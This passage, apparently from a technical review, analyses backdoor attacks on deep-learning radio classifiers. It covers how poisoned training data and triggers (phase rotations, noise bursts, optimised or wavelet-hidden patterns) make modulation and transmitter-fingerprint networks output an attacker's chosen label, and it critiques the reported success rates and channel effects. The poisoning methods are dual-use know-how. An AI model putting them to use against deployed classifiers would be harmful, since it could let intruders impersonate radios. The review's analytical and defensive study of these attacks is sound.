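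One can picture a segment's features as a point in a space that the last layer divides into regions, one for each label. Ordinary 8PSK and ordinary BPSK form separate groups there. The poisoned segments are labeled BPSK, but their points lie close to where 8PSK segments with the burst would fall, so training has to extend the BPSK region over that area to label them correctly. After training, the point for a real 8PSK signal with the burst falls inside the extension, and the classifier labels the signal BPSK. Ordinary 8PSK signals keep their label because their points lie elsewhere.

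This only works if the attacker's g is close to the victim's. Huang and colleagues assume a receiver with a trained network of a known design, and they fine-tune that network on the poisoned data. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters, so it may change the features only slightly. A victim who trained another design from scratch would get different features, and two segments that coincide in the attacker's feature space might be far apart in the victim's. Huang and colleagues do not test this case.

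At each noise level the training set had 250 segments of 8PSK, 150 of ordinary BPSK and 100 of poisoned BPSK. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the burst from 20 to 60 samples. Longer bursts succeeded more often, and errors on clean signals stayed fairly low throughout. They chose 40 samples and report a success rate of almost 100% at every SNR. The classifier made few errors on clean signals above −5 dB.

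Each success rate comes from 200 triggered signals. If all 200 succeed, the true rate is very probably above 98%, so the sample size is a minor weakness. Testing with only two classes is a larger one. Huang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, and here the only wrong label for an 8PSK signal is BPSK. With eleven classes, a burst that merely confused the network would spread its predictions across ten wrong labels, and perhaps few predictions would match the target.

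It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. A burst of 40 samples covers almost a third of the segment and might disturb an untampered network too, but Huang and colleagues do not report testing this. They give the burst's length but not its power, and describe its values as uniformly distributed in one passage and normally distributed in another. However, the training set has 250 segments for each of the two labels, so the attack's high success in heavy noise cannot come from a preference for a more common label. That success does suggest that the burst stands out clearly from the noise, because the network can barely recognise the modulation at those noise levels.

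Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who transmits the burst on top of someone else's 8PSK signal. Such an attacker can't know where the receiver will cut the recording into segments, so placing the burst at random is sensible. But the simulation always places the whole burst inside one segment. A 40-sample burst that started at an arbitrary moment would fall inside one segment only about 70% of the time, and would otherwise be split between two neighbouring segments. The simulation also adds the burst directly to the received samples, which assumes that the channel leaves it unchanged.

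### Random-location noise and input-agnostic patterns

Two later attacks use triggers that need no features from a trained network. Li, Jiang and colleagues proposed the first in 2023. According to *Physical Backdoor Attack*, the attacker uses weak Gaussian noise to change the amplitude of samples at random locations. The network cannot rely on the trigger's position, and an inspector has no fixed position to examine. A convolutional network can still recognize the trigger fairly well because its filters cover the whole segment.

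The second, by Vavilapalli, Baishya and colleagues (2024), is input-agnostic, meaning that the attacker adds one fixed pattern to any signal, whatever it contains. The pattern has separate parts for I and Q, which the attacker obtains from two random lists of numbers, a and b, by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. The procedure removes from b whatever it has in common with a:

$$b' = b-\frac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\,a .$$

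The dot product of a and b′ is then zero, so neither has a component along the other. An attacker can prepare such a pattern in advance without knowing what the transmitter will send.

Both triggers appear in a comparison by Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*; the same two researchers wrote *Physical Backdoor Attack*. They simulated OFDM signals in eleven modulations, with three-path fading and a random phase for each OFDM symbol. In their account both older attacks alter the samples after reception. The convolutional network gave the target label to the following shares of triggered signals:

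| SNR | Random-location noise | Input-agnostic pattern |
|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% |

Random guessing among eleven classes would succeed 9% of the time, so both triggers have some effect even at −16 dB, where the noise has forty times the power of the signal. But both success rates are far below those in the two-class experiments. Salmi and Bogucka attribute the decline at low SNR to noise masking the triggers. The success rate fell less for their own trigger, which is added to the signal before simulated transmission, at a position chosen by an explanation method.

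Salmi and Bogucka also write that the comparison is fair because every attack had the same poisoning ratio, about 4%. They calculate this as 20 divided by 512 and describe it as the share of samples altered within a signal. The paper does not state the poisoning rate in the usual sense, the share of training examples that are poisoned, so it is hard to tell whether the older attacks did badly because of their triggers or because they had too few poisoned examples. The 20 is also puzzling. Salmi and Bogucka call it the window size, but the set-up uses windows of 32 or 64 samples, and 20 is the number of 32-sample windows in an OFDM symbol.

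*Physical Backdoor Attack* suggests that the poisoning rate matters a good deal. At a rate of 15%, the input-agnostic pattern reached 95% success at 8 dB. At 5%, success dropped below 70% on the noisiest signals. This simulation used 128 carriers instead of 512, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but both show the pattern weakening in noise.

### Triggers optimised during training

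An attacker who controls the training can use the optimiser to design the trigger. Zhao, Tang and colleagues took this approach in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* (2023), assuming that the attacker works for a company that trains models for customers. They thought the 2019 rotation was too conspicuous because the rotated points lie where normal signals have none, so an outlier filter could remove them.

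Their trigger alters a tenth of the samples in a segment, about 100 out of 1,024. It starts as random noise with the same spread as the clean data. During training, the program updates the network's parameters as usual and also updates the values of the trigger, δ, so as to reduce

$$\sum_{x\in D_{\text{altered}}}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x);\theta),\,y_t\big)+\beta\,M\big(T(x),x\big)\Big].$$

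Here T(x) is segment x with δ added, θ now stands for the network's parameters, and M is the mean squared difference between the triggered and clean segments. The first term rewards triggers that produce the target label, and the second penalises conspicuous triggers. The constants α and β, set to 0.3 and 0.2 in the experiments, control the balance between the two terms.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 24 modulations from RadioML 2018.01A, targeting each in turn and poisoning 10% of the training segments. The success rate was 100%, and it made no real difference whether the altered samples were together at the start of the segment, at regular intervals or at random positions. Clean accuracy was between 92.1% and 92.5%, against 92.5% for an untampered network. The success rate was already high and stable with 4% of the segments poisoned, and also with about 60 altered samples per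 poisoned segment.

A 100% success rate is much stronger evidence with 24 classes than with two, because random guessing would pick the target class only about 4% of the time. A bias toward the more common label could hardly matter either, since the network classifies clean signals so well.

However, Zhao and colleagues used only the segments at +30 dB, a very favourable level at which the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power. The penalty term reduced the trigger's energy from 80–90% of the signal's to about 1.2%, which is still twelve times the energy of the noise. Since all of it falls on a tenth of the samples, the trigger has over a hundred times the noise's power at the points it alters. At 10 dB, the approximate SNR of the over-the-air recordings made for this data set, the noise would have about eight times the trigger's total energy. A trigger optimised at that noise level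 might still work, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

Zhao and colleagues describe the data as WiFi samples captured with a laboratory radio, although the public file is probably simulated. Either way, the trigger did not pass through the channel, because the attack assumes that malware inside the receiver adds it after the signal arrives.

Optimising the trigger also makes a trojan harder to distinguish from an adversarial example. Each update moves δ in the direction that makes the current network more likely to output the target label, which is also how universal perturbations are computed. The trigger might therefore partly work on a network trained on clean data, and the published success rates do not separate this effect from the trojan's. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because retraining would remove only the trojan.

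### Generated triggers and wavelet hiding

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) use a generative adversarial network to produce adaptive triggers. Such a system trains two networks against each other, typically one that generates candidates and one that tries to tell them from genuine data. According to *Physical Backdoor Attack*, this lets the attacker tailor triggers to different radio applications. The attacker does not have to know in advance what will look normal in each application, as they would when designing a pattern by hand.

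Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification*, use a wavelet transform to hide the trigger in the signal's fine structure. The transform splits a signal into slowly and quickly varying parts. In its simplest form, it replaces two neighbouring samples with their average and half their difference, so samples of 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.8 and 0.1. If an attacker changes the half-difference to 0.12 and reverses the transform, the samples become 0.92 and 0.68. Their average is still 0.8, and the change is easy to miss on a plot.

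Zhang and colleagues combine this transform with singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns ranked by strength. They embed the trigger in the resulting components. Because every signal has its own components, the trigger differs between signals, and comparing poisoned segments will not reveal a common waveform. In their tests, the attack was more effective and harder to notice than existing methods, and it evaded several defences. *Physical Backdoor Attack* classifies it as a clean-label attack.

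To add a trigger that depends on the signal, an attacker must first have the signal, then transform it and transform it back. Someone editing a file can do this, and so can the owner of a transmitter before sending the signal. A third party can hardly do it to another station's transmission, because the signal would reach the receiver before the attacker had computed the trigger. A fixed pattern such as the input-agnostic one has no such restriction, though the attacker would still have to deliver it at the right strength.

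### The designs in numbers

The success rates below should be read alongside the number of classes, because a random guess is more likely to hit the target when there are fewer classes. The figures for random-location noise and the input-agnostic pattern, and the second row for rotation, come from re-tests by researchers with a competing attack.

| Trigger and experiment | Label access | Data | Classes | Poisoning rate | Success | Transmitted by radio? |
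|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Changes labels | RadioML 2016.10a (simulated) | 2 | About 6% of the training segments | Above 90% at all SNRs | No; edited stored samples |
| Phase rotation, re-test in *Physical Backdoor Attack* | Changes labels | Simulated OFDM | 11 | 12% | 95% at 8 dB | No |
| Hidden burst, Huang and colleagues | Leaves labels correct | RadioML 2016.10a (simulated) | 2 | 20% (40% of the target class) | Almost 100% at all SNRs | No; added to received samples |
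| Random-location noise, re-test by Salmi and Bogucka | Not stated in the re-test | Simulated OFDM | 11 | Not stated | 22.7% at −16 dB, 73.6% at 16 dB | No |
| Input-agnostic pattern, re-test by Salmi and Bogucka | Not stated in the re-test | Simulated OFDM | 11 | Not stated | 41.4% at −16 dB, 80.5% at 16 dB | No |
| Input-agnostic pattern, re-test in *Physical Backdoor Attack* | Not stated in the re-test | Simulated OFDM | 11 | 15% | 95% at 8 dB | No |
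| Optimised trigger, Zhao and colleagues | Changes labels and controls training | RadioML 2018.01A at +30 dB (probably simulated) | 24 | 10% | 100% | No; assumes malware in the receiver |

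## Trojans in classifiers that identify individual transmitters

Even a weak trigger can be stronger than the fingerprint an emitter classifier relies on, whereas a trojan in a modulation classifier has to override a large difference between signals. Suppose a transmitter's I circuit has 2% more gain than its Q circuit. The transmitter then sends the intended signal plus a mirror image with a hundredth of its amplitude, or a ten-thousandth of its energy. A trigger with 0.2% of the signal's energy would have twenty times the energy of the mirror image, but would hardly show on an IQ plot.

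Emitter classifiers should therefore learn weak triggers readily, and in the published experiments they do. However, a wrong label is weak evidence that a trigger worked, because these classifiers also confuse radios when no trojan is present. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* describes an untampered network that learned to tell four radios apart with a training accuracy of 99.95%. When the radios transmitted again later that day from other positions, the network labelled 98.71% of radio 4's signals as radio 3. A trojan test under those conditions, with radio 3 as the target label, would have measured a nearly perfect success rate on radio 4 even without a trigger. In the same study, 95.96% of an outsider's replayed signals passed as coming from a legitimate radio.

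A tester also cannot compare the trigger with a fixed fingerprint, because *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) models the fingerprint as taking its final form only at the receiver. High accuracy does not show which features a network uses. In *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, Han (2026) sorted 134 WiSig transmitters into their four hardware generations and tested whether a network could identify the generation of radios left out of its training. The real grouping scored better than all 999 random groupings of the same sizes, but its score was too low to prove that the signals carried any information about the generation. Han could not rule out that the radios' positions in the test grid caused the better score. A trigger that changes labels on WiSig may therefore be overriding a feature of the hardware generation or the position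 rather than one radio's fingerprint.

### A trigger trained together with the network

Tang and colleagues' attack extends the one that Tianming Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, and the attacker is again an employee of the training provider. The training program adjusts both the network's parameters, θ, and the trigger's values, δ, to minimise the same loss as before. The loss has three parts: a clean term for ordinary signals, a poison term with weight α that rewards the target label, and a penalty with weight β on the trigger's size, which discourages conspicuous triggers.

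Each round of training adjusts δ and then θ. The clean term does not depend on δ and the size penalty does not depend on θ, so only the poison term links the two. Optimizing this term makes the network more sensitive to the current trigger and moves the trigger towards what the network already responds to.

In the emitter tests, the size penalty cut the trigger's energy from more than one and a half times the signal's energy to 0.24% of it or less. The success rate stayed above 99% with or without the penalty, so almost all of the energy in the unpenalized trigger was unnecessary, at least when nothing disturbed the trigger between the attacker's software and the classifier.

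For the emitter tests, Tang and colleagues used the ORACLE recordings of 16 radios and a small convolutional network like the one Sankhe and colleagues had designed for those recordings. They altered about 12 of the 128 samples in a segment and compared placing the changes at the start, at regular intervals, and at random positions. The table gives the results for altered segments with changed labels and for a clean-label version. Without a trojan, the network classified 98.2% of clean segments correctly.

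| Labels of altered segments | Altered samples | Success, 16 radios | Clean accuracy, 16 radios | Trigger energy, 16 radios (share of signal) | Success, 24 modulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | At the start | 99.28% | 97.7% | 0.24% | 100% |
| Changed | At regular intervals | 99.55% | 98.6% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Changed | At random positions | 99.61% | 98.3% | 0.11% | 100% |
| Unchanged | At the start | 99.80% | 98.1% | 6.9% | 99.54% |
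| Unchanged | At regular intervals | 99.96% | 98.3% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Unchanged | At random positions | 100% | 97.7% | 6.2% | 100% |

(For random positions with changed labels, Tang and colleagues' own results table has a trigger energy of 1.1%. Their chart has 0.11%, which also fits their text, so the larger figure is probably a misprint.)

With 16 radios, a random guess would hit the target about 6% of the time. Tang and colleagues also made each radio the target in turn when they changed labels. The success rate hardly varied, so the attacker could choose which radio to impersonate, unlike an attacker who trojans a pre-trained encoder. The modulation results with changed labels match those of the 2023 version, which used the same method and data.

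The trigger's placement made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because convolutional networks are poor at capturing the order of events in time. A simpler explanation may be that their algorithm takes the positions as a fixed input. "Random" then means that the attacker draws the positions once and puts the same values there in every triggered segment. The test therefore does not show that the network would recognise the trigger if it arrived a few samples early or late.

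The main experiments poisoned up to 10% of the training segments. In a separate test with changed labels, the attack's success rate was already high and stable with about 1.4% of segments poisoned, for both radios and modulations. The emitter training set had two million segments, so 1.4% is about 28,000 segments, which would last less than a second in total at ORACLE's five million samples a second. Altering about eight samples per segment was also enough.

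### What the clean-label version requires

In the clean-label version, the altered segments keep their true labels, y, and the attacker replaces the poison term with its reciprocal:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x+\eta);\theta),\,y\big)}.$$

This quantity is small when the ordinary loss is large, so training now pushes the network to misclassify the triggered segments. The extra noise η covers the whole segment, and the program adjusts it until the network gives all 16 radios about equal probability. This partly masks the true fingerprint, so the network relies more on the trigger. η is limited to a thousandth of the signal's typical amplitude, which puts it at least 60 dB below the signal. Even so, when Tang and colleagues trained without the size penalty, adding η cut the trigger's energy in the emitter tests from more than 2.4 times the signal's energy to about half the signal's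 energy.

Despite its name, this version requires the attacker to change the training loss as well as the signals. A network trained on the same recordings with an ordinary loss would only learn that a triggered signal from radio 7 comes from radio 7. The result is therefore not evidence that someone could implant this trojan by transmitting signals for an organisation to record and label.

The published formula does not include the target label. It pushes triggered signals away from their true label, but with 16 radios there are 15 wrong labels, and Tang and colleagues do not explain what makes the network output the target label rather than another wrong one. They report near-perfect success for three randomly chosen targets, so their program presumably did something that the formula omits.

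When the poisoned examples keep their true labels, the trigger has 30 to 55 times as much energy in the emitter tests. All of that energy falls on a tenth of the signal's samples, where the trigger has about two-thirds of the signal's average power. In the modulation tests, it is nearly as strong as the signal on those samples. Tang and colleagues still call the trigger stealthy because its energy is far below that of the whole signal. The clean-label emitter attack also needed a higher poisoning rate, about 4%, to succeed more than 99% of the time.

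### How favourable the conditions were

All the ORACLE recordings in these tests were made at 2 feet. Tang and colleagues trained on 80% of the segments and tested on the rest, so each radio's test signals reached the receiver under much the same conditions as its training signals. The trojan was therefore never tested on a fingerprint that a different channel had changed. The data set also includes recordings from longer distances, and *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* uses those from 14, 26, 38 and 50 feet. Conditions in the modulation tests were just as favourable, with every segment at +30 dB.

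The attacker is assumed to insert the trigger inside the receiver, so the trigger does not pass through the radio channel. This gives the attacker exact control over each of the trigger's values and positions, which explains how a trigger with one or two thousandths of the signal's energy could work so reliably.

Tang and colleagues report no test of either version's trigger on an untampered network, a test that is especially important for an optimised trigger. On the scale Ma and colleagues use for adversarial waveforms, the ratio of added power to signal power in decibels, Tang's triggers are at about −30 to −26 dB when the labels are changed and −12 dB when they are not. The clean-label trigger is strong enough that it could plausibly confuse an untampered network too. Tang and colleagues report that their trojaned networks passed two detection tests, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, but such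 tests do not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the training.

### A trigger placed by an explanation method

Tianya Zhao and colleagues, a different group from Tianming Zhao's, assumed a much weaker attacker, who controls a tenth of the stored recordings and their labels but has no control over the training. The attacker must prepare the trigger before the victim starts training.

To choose where to put the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute network on the available recordings and examines it with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for finding which parts of an input influenced a network's output. Zhao and colleagues divide each 256-sample segment into eight blocks of 32 samples. LIME makes many copies of a segment, sets randomly chosen blocks to zero in each, and records the substitute network's output. It then fits a linear model that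 predicts the output from which blocks remain, with copies closer to the original counting more. If the target radio's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3 whenever block 5 is missing but barely changes when other blocks are missing, block 5 gets a large weight in the linear model. The attacker averages each block's weight over the target radio's segments and puts the trigger in the block with the highest average.

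The idea depends on the victim's network using the same part of the signal as the substitute. Zhao and colleagues argue that it should, since fingerprints come from the device, not the network's design. This is plausible if every segment starts at the same point in a packet, but less convincing if segments come from arbitrary points in a stream, because block 5 would then hold a different part of the transmission each time.

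To choose the trigger's values, the attacker trains an autoencoder on the same recordings. Its encoder condenses a signal into a list of features, and its decoder reconstructs the signal from them. The attacker encodes the target radio's segments, averages the results, and keeps only the part that corresponds to the chosen block. Averaging removes much of what varies between segments, such as the transmitted data and the surroundings. Zhao and colleagues want the trigger to carry features of the target device so that the victim's network naturally learns to connect the two.

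They tested three kinds of network on raw samples, namely a plain multilayer network (MLP), a convolutional network, and a GRU, which processes a signal in order and carries information forward from earlier samples. They also tested a second convolutional network on spectrograms. The WiFi data came from 16 ORACLE radios, 130 WiSig cards and 58 cards in an earlier set called CORES, and they also tested the three sets combined. The table gives each success rate followed by the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same network trained on unaltered data.

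| Data | MLP, raw samples | Convolutional, raw samples | GRU, raw samples | Convolutional, spectrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 99.5% (−6.6) | 97.9% (−6.3) | 97.1% (−3.4) | 93.8% (−0.6) |
| WiSig | 99.4% (+0.8) | 97.8% (−2.0) | 97.8% (+0.4) | 99.2% (+0.5) |
| CORES | 100% (+0.3) | 100% (+0.2) | 99.9% (−0.2) | Over 99.9% (0.0) |
| Combined | 99.8% (+0.8) | 97.3% (+0.3) | 97.8% (−0.4) | 93.3% (−0.4) |

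These success rates are far above chance, which is 6% for ORACLE and below 1% for WiSig. But the target was the first device in every test, so the results provide little evidence on whether some radios are harder to impersonate than others.

Clean accuracy on ORACLE fell by more than six points, which would alert anyone who knew how well the network should perform and defeats the trojan's aim of preserving accuracy on clean signals. The likely reason is that the ORACLE radios are all the same model and differ very little. When a tenth of the recordings have false labels, a network that cannot cleanly separate the trigger from the radios' fingerprints will start to mislabel ordinary signals too. Tang's attack on the same radios lowered clean accuracy by at most about half a point. Control over training may explain some of the difference, but Tang also had nearly twenty times as many segments,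 all from one distance, so the two results do not isolate the cause.

When the network worked on spectrograms, the attack's success rate fell by about four percentage points on ORACLE and on the combined data, but rose slightly on WiSig. Zhao and colleagues write that success falls with spectrograms, and suggest that the conversion weakens the trigger while making the fingerprint clearer. On the group's own recordings of ten LoRa devices, success was high for the two networks that took raw samples as input and lower for the one that took spectrograms. Clean accuracy on LoRa also dropped, most of all for the GRU and the spectrogram network.

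### How much the careful design contributes

Zhao and colleagues compared their trigger with three simpler ones: random noise imitating channel noise, a strong disturbance of the first eight samples, and noise confined to the block LIME had chosen. The contrast was clearest for the GRU.

| Trigger | Success on ORACLE, GRU | Success on CORES, GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Noise imitating the channel | 15.7% | 28.9% |
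| Disturbance of the first eight samples | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Noise in the block LIME chose | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Autoencoder values in the block LIME chose | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Confining the trigger to one place clearly helps, but the table does not show that choosing that place with LIME matters. Disturbing the first eight samples worked almost as well without any explanation method, although that disturbance was much larger. A fairer test of LIME would put the same noise in a block that LIME ranked low, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

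The autoencoder made even less difference to the attack's success rate. Across the sixteen combinations of WiFi data and network, the success rates with the autoencoder's values and with plain noise in the same block differed by no more than about two percentage points, and plain noise did better in six. The autoencoder's advantages are a smaller trigger and, in some cases, less damage to clean accuracy. With the MLP on ORACLE, clean accuracy was 65% with the autoencoder's values and 60% with noise. In the same group's later attack on pre-trained encoders, Zhao and colleagues used plain noise bursts because they had no target recordings from which to derive anything better.

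Like Tang's group, Zhao and colleagues did not try their trigger on an untampered network, and a trigger made from the target's features might well push such a network towards the target. The comparison with noise also helps make up for this missing control, because plain noise contains nothing of the target radio, yet it succeeded about as often. Most of the effect therefore likely comes from the false labels in the training data, and someone who can relabel a tenth of a data set probably has little need for an elaborate trigger.

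### What a transmitter could send

Neither experiment sent a trigger by radio. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* places earlier versions of Tang's attack and later versions of Zhao's among attacks that alter a data set after the signals are received. Zhao's assumptions are still closer to the situation of an attacker with a transmitter, because once the network is in use, Zhao's attacker can only submit signals to it, whereas Tang's rewrites samples inside the receiver. A journal version by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems*, adds a test under domain shift.

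The trigger's shape also affects how accurately a radio can transmit it. In two of Tang's placements, the trigger changes only isolated samples. A transmitter's smoothing filter would spread each change over several samples, so the transmitted trigger would differ from the one the network had learned. Zhao's continuous block of 32 samples is easier to transmit, but its values came from software, and no one checked how closely a real transmitter could reproduce them.

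Both triggers also occupy fixed places in the segment. A sender can put them there if the receiver always starts a segment at the beginning of a packet. If the receiver cuts up a continuous stream, the sender does not know where the cuts will fall and would have to repeat the trigger in every segment to keep the false label for a whole transmission. With ORACLE's settings, a segment lasts about 26 microseconds.

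Both experiments tested the trigger only on signals from radios in the training data. An intruder would often use a radio outside that data, and the trigger would have to override that radio's unfamiliar fingerprint. Researchers could test this without transmitting anything by leaving one ORACLE radio out of training and adding the trigger to its recordings.

Transmitters can produce deliberate marks that resemble hardware faults. Sankhe and colleagues made similar radios easier to tell apart by adding controlled imperfections in software, with little effect on the bit error rate. *Replicating the Signature* describes how an impersonator can estimate a target's faults from an intercepted signal and build them into the bits of a new transmission. A distortion of this kind affects the whole signal, so its position in the segment would matter less than for Tang's or Zhao's trigger, though neither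 group tried one. An attacker who can copy the target's faults well would have little reason to plant a trojan, which is mainly useful when the copy is poor or the attacker has never recorded the target.

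## Calculating what the radio channel does to a trigger

None of the triggers described so far has passed through a real radio channel. The received-signal equation can predict part of what would happen if one did. With the echoes written as a convolution, the equation is

$$r(t)=e^{\,j(2\pi\Delta f\,t+\phi)}\,(h*x)(t)+n(t).$$

The figures below are calculations from this equation under simple assumptions. Nobody measured them on a radio. They cover three kinds of trigger:

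- a constant rotation, which turns x into $e^{j\theta}x$, as in the 2019 attack
- an added pattern p, which turns x into x + p
- an amplitude distortion, which keeps each sample's phase but changes its amplitude from a to g(a), as an overdriven amplifier does

### A constant rotation

The angle θ is the same at every instant and on every path, so it comes out of the convolution:

$$h*(e^{j\theta}x)=e^{j\theta}(h*x).$$

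A constant rotation by θ therefore passes unchanged through any linear channel, whether its echoes stay fixed or change during the segment. A frequency offset makes the points turn steadily but leaves the extra θ in place. A timing error does not affect θ, and ordinary receiver noise has no preferred phase.

The received signal now has a total phase of φ + θ, and nothing in the recording separates the two. A 30° trigger sent when φ is 20° gives the same recording as no trigger when φ is 50°. The attacker can transmit without knowing the channel, as Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write, but the classifier can recognise the rotation only if φ is known or stays within a narrow range.

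In practice φ could take any value. Sathyanarayanan (2024) explains in *Characterization of intended and unintended RF emissions* that the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators are not synchronised, so the phase between them is arbitrary. φ also depends on distance. At 900 MHz the wavelength is 33 cm, so moving an antenna less than 3 cm along the signal path changes the phase by 30°.

Suppose φ is uniformly random, so every angle from 0° to 360° is equally likely. Adding 30° to φ gives another uniformly random angle. Rotated and unrotated QAM16 therefore have the same distribution at the receiver, and no classifier can tell them apart.

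Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled QAM16 segments and 100 rotated ones relabelled 8PSK. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the labels' actual shares, so for any signal that is clearly QAM16, the best possible network gives 8PSK a probability of 100/1,100, or about 9%. QAM16 gets the other 91%, so the network labels the signal QAM16. If the attacker instead replaces 100 of 800 QAM16 segments, as the 2019 experiment appears to have done, the probability of 8PSK rises to 12.5%, but the label is still QAM16. A large network could memorise the 100 altered segments, but that would not help with new signals.

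Random phase also ties the attack's success rate to the classifier's error rate on clean signals. If triggered and clean QAM16 are indistinguishable, the network must label both as 8PSK equally often. A 90% success rate would then mean that the network labeled only 10% of clean QAM16 segments correctly. Even if it labeled every 8PSK segment correctly, its clean accuracy over the two classes could not exceed 55%.

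### The phase cues in RadioML

The 2019 results do not fit this prediction, because the attack worked with little loss of clean accuracy. The phases in RadioML 2016.10a therefore cannot have been uniformly random, at least for QAM16. The QAM16 grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so only the phase modulo 90° matters, and these phases must have clustered enough for a rotated grid to look unusual.

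The published description of the generator makes such clustering plausible. O'Shea and West name random carrier phase among the effects present in virtually every real system, but they do not list a simulation step that draws a random phase. They used the dynamic channel block in GNU Radio, a free toolkit for software radio. The settings in GNU Radio's *dynamic_channel_model.h* cover frequency drift, sample-clock drift, fading and noise, but not initial carrier phase.

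Frequency drift can scramble the phase, but only slowly. In the RadioML generator the frequency offset follows a random walk, a series of small random steps. RML22, a later simulated data set meant to correct RadioML 2016's errors, has steps of about 0.01 Hz per sample at 30,000 samples a second, according to *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025). If a walk with steps of that size starts from zero, the typical phase error after n samples is

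$$\frac{2\pi\times 0.01}{30{,}000}\sqrt{\frac{n^3}{3}}\ \text{radians}.$$

That is 0.1° after 128 samples and about 28° after 5,500, enough to badly blur a grid that repeats every 90°. So how much of the phase survives in RadioML depends on how long each simulation ran before the program cut out a segment, which O'Shea and West do not state.

The range of phases also depends on the type of fading. In Rayleigh fading there is no dominant direct path, and over a long enough time the combined phase takes every value. Rician fading includes a steady direct path, which can keep the phase near one value if that path is strong enough. The GNU Radio block offers both types. A simulation that restarted with the same random seed could also repeat the same phases.

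Sathyanarayanan's RML22 removes these cues by drawing the phase uniformly at random and starting the frequency offset at a random value. Its error analysis of RadioML 2016 covers the offset simulation, the channel and the order in which the generator applied the effects.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's own paper has further evidence that the data set's phases were not uniformly random. When they randomly rotated the training signals as a defence, clean accuracy at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%. When they rotated the test signals as well, it fell to 37%. (Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so this test presumably had more than two.) Rotating signals whose phases are already uniformly random leaves their distribution unchanged, so it should not have reduced accuracy. The networks had probably been using the uneven phases to classify clean signals too, though a poorly trained network could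 also explain part of the drop.

Anyone with the file can check whether the phases cluster by raising every sample of the high-SNR QAM16 segments to the fourth power and averaging the results over all the segments. A phase of φ rotates the fourth power by 4φ, so uniformly random phases would cancel and leave an average near zero. An average clearly different from zero would show that the phases cluster.

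Until someone tests it over the air, the rotation attack is best regarded as an attack on recordings with a stable phase. Some receivers restore a phase reference by measuring φ from a known section at the start of each packet. If the transmitter rotated the whole packet, this correction removes θ along with φ. The rotation remains only if the transmitter left the known section unrotated.

### An added pattern with the wrong phase

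The channel acts on an added pattern just as it acts on the signal. The receiver records the ordinary signal plus an altered pattern, q, where

$$q(t)=e^{\,j(2\pi\Delta f\,t+\phi)}\,(h*p)(t).$$

To see how recognisable q still is, compare it with the original p. Multiply the I values of the two patterns sample by sample, do the same for Q, add up all the products, and scale the total so that a perfect match scores 1:

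$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Re}\sum_k p_k^{*}\,q_k}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

A filter in a convolutional network computes sums of this kind, so ρ is a reasonable first model of a network that has learned one fixed template. Real networks combine many filters and can do better than a single template.

If the pattern arrives with a phase error of φ and no other change, the match is ρ = cos φ. An error of 23° lowers the match to 0.92, 60° halves it, and 90° reduces it to zero. At 180° the match is −1, and the pattern counts as evidence against the trigger. If the phase is uniformly random, the match is at least 0.9 about one time in seven.

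A frequency offset rotates the pattern's phase further with each sample, so the damage depends on the offset, the segment length and the sampling rate. At a million samples a second, an offset of 500 Hz rotates the phase by 360° × 500 × 128 / 1,000,000, or 23°, over 128 samples. The table assumes that the pattern's energy is spread evenly over the segment. "Aligned at the start" means the phase error is zero at the first sample, and "best case" means the starting phase is the most favourable one.

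| Samples per second | Segment | Offset | Total turn | Match, aligned at the start | Match, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 samples | 500 Hz | 23° | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 1,024 samples | 500 Hz | 184° | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| 5 million | 128 samples | 4,900 Hz | 45° | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 30,000 | 128 samples | 500 Hz | 768° | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The third row uses the sampling rate and 2.45 GHz carrier that GENESYS Lab gives for ORACLE, with an assumed oscillator mismatch of two parts per million. The last row uses RML22's largest permitted offset. RML22's sampling rate is so low that a segment lasts over 4 milliseconds. The phase turns more than twice in that time, which makes a fixed template useless. RML22 also simulates motion, with Doppler shifts of up to 70 Hz. These can turn the phase of a single path by 107° during the segment, so the channel does not stay constant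 even within one segment.

Short patterns tolerate frequency offset better. Over 40 samples at a million samples a second, an offset of 500 Hz rotates the phase by only 7°. However, the phase at which the pattern starts is still unknown, no matter how short the pattern is.

### Timing errors and echoes

Noise-like patterns, in which each sample is unrelated to the next, are very sensitive to timing. If a 128-sample pattern arrives one sample late, each sample lines up with the wrong template value. The products mostly cancel, leaving a chance match of typically 0.06, positive or negative. A timing error of half a sample lowers the match to about 0.64.

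Oscillator errors contribute very little to the timing error. A sample clock that is off by two parts per million drifts by less than a thousandth of a sample over 128 samples. Not knowing where a continuous recording was cut into segments causes a much larger error.

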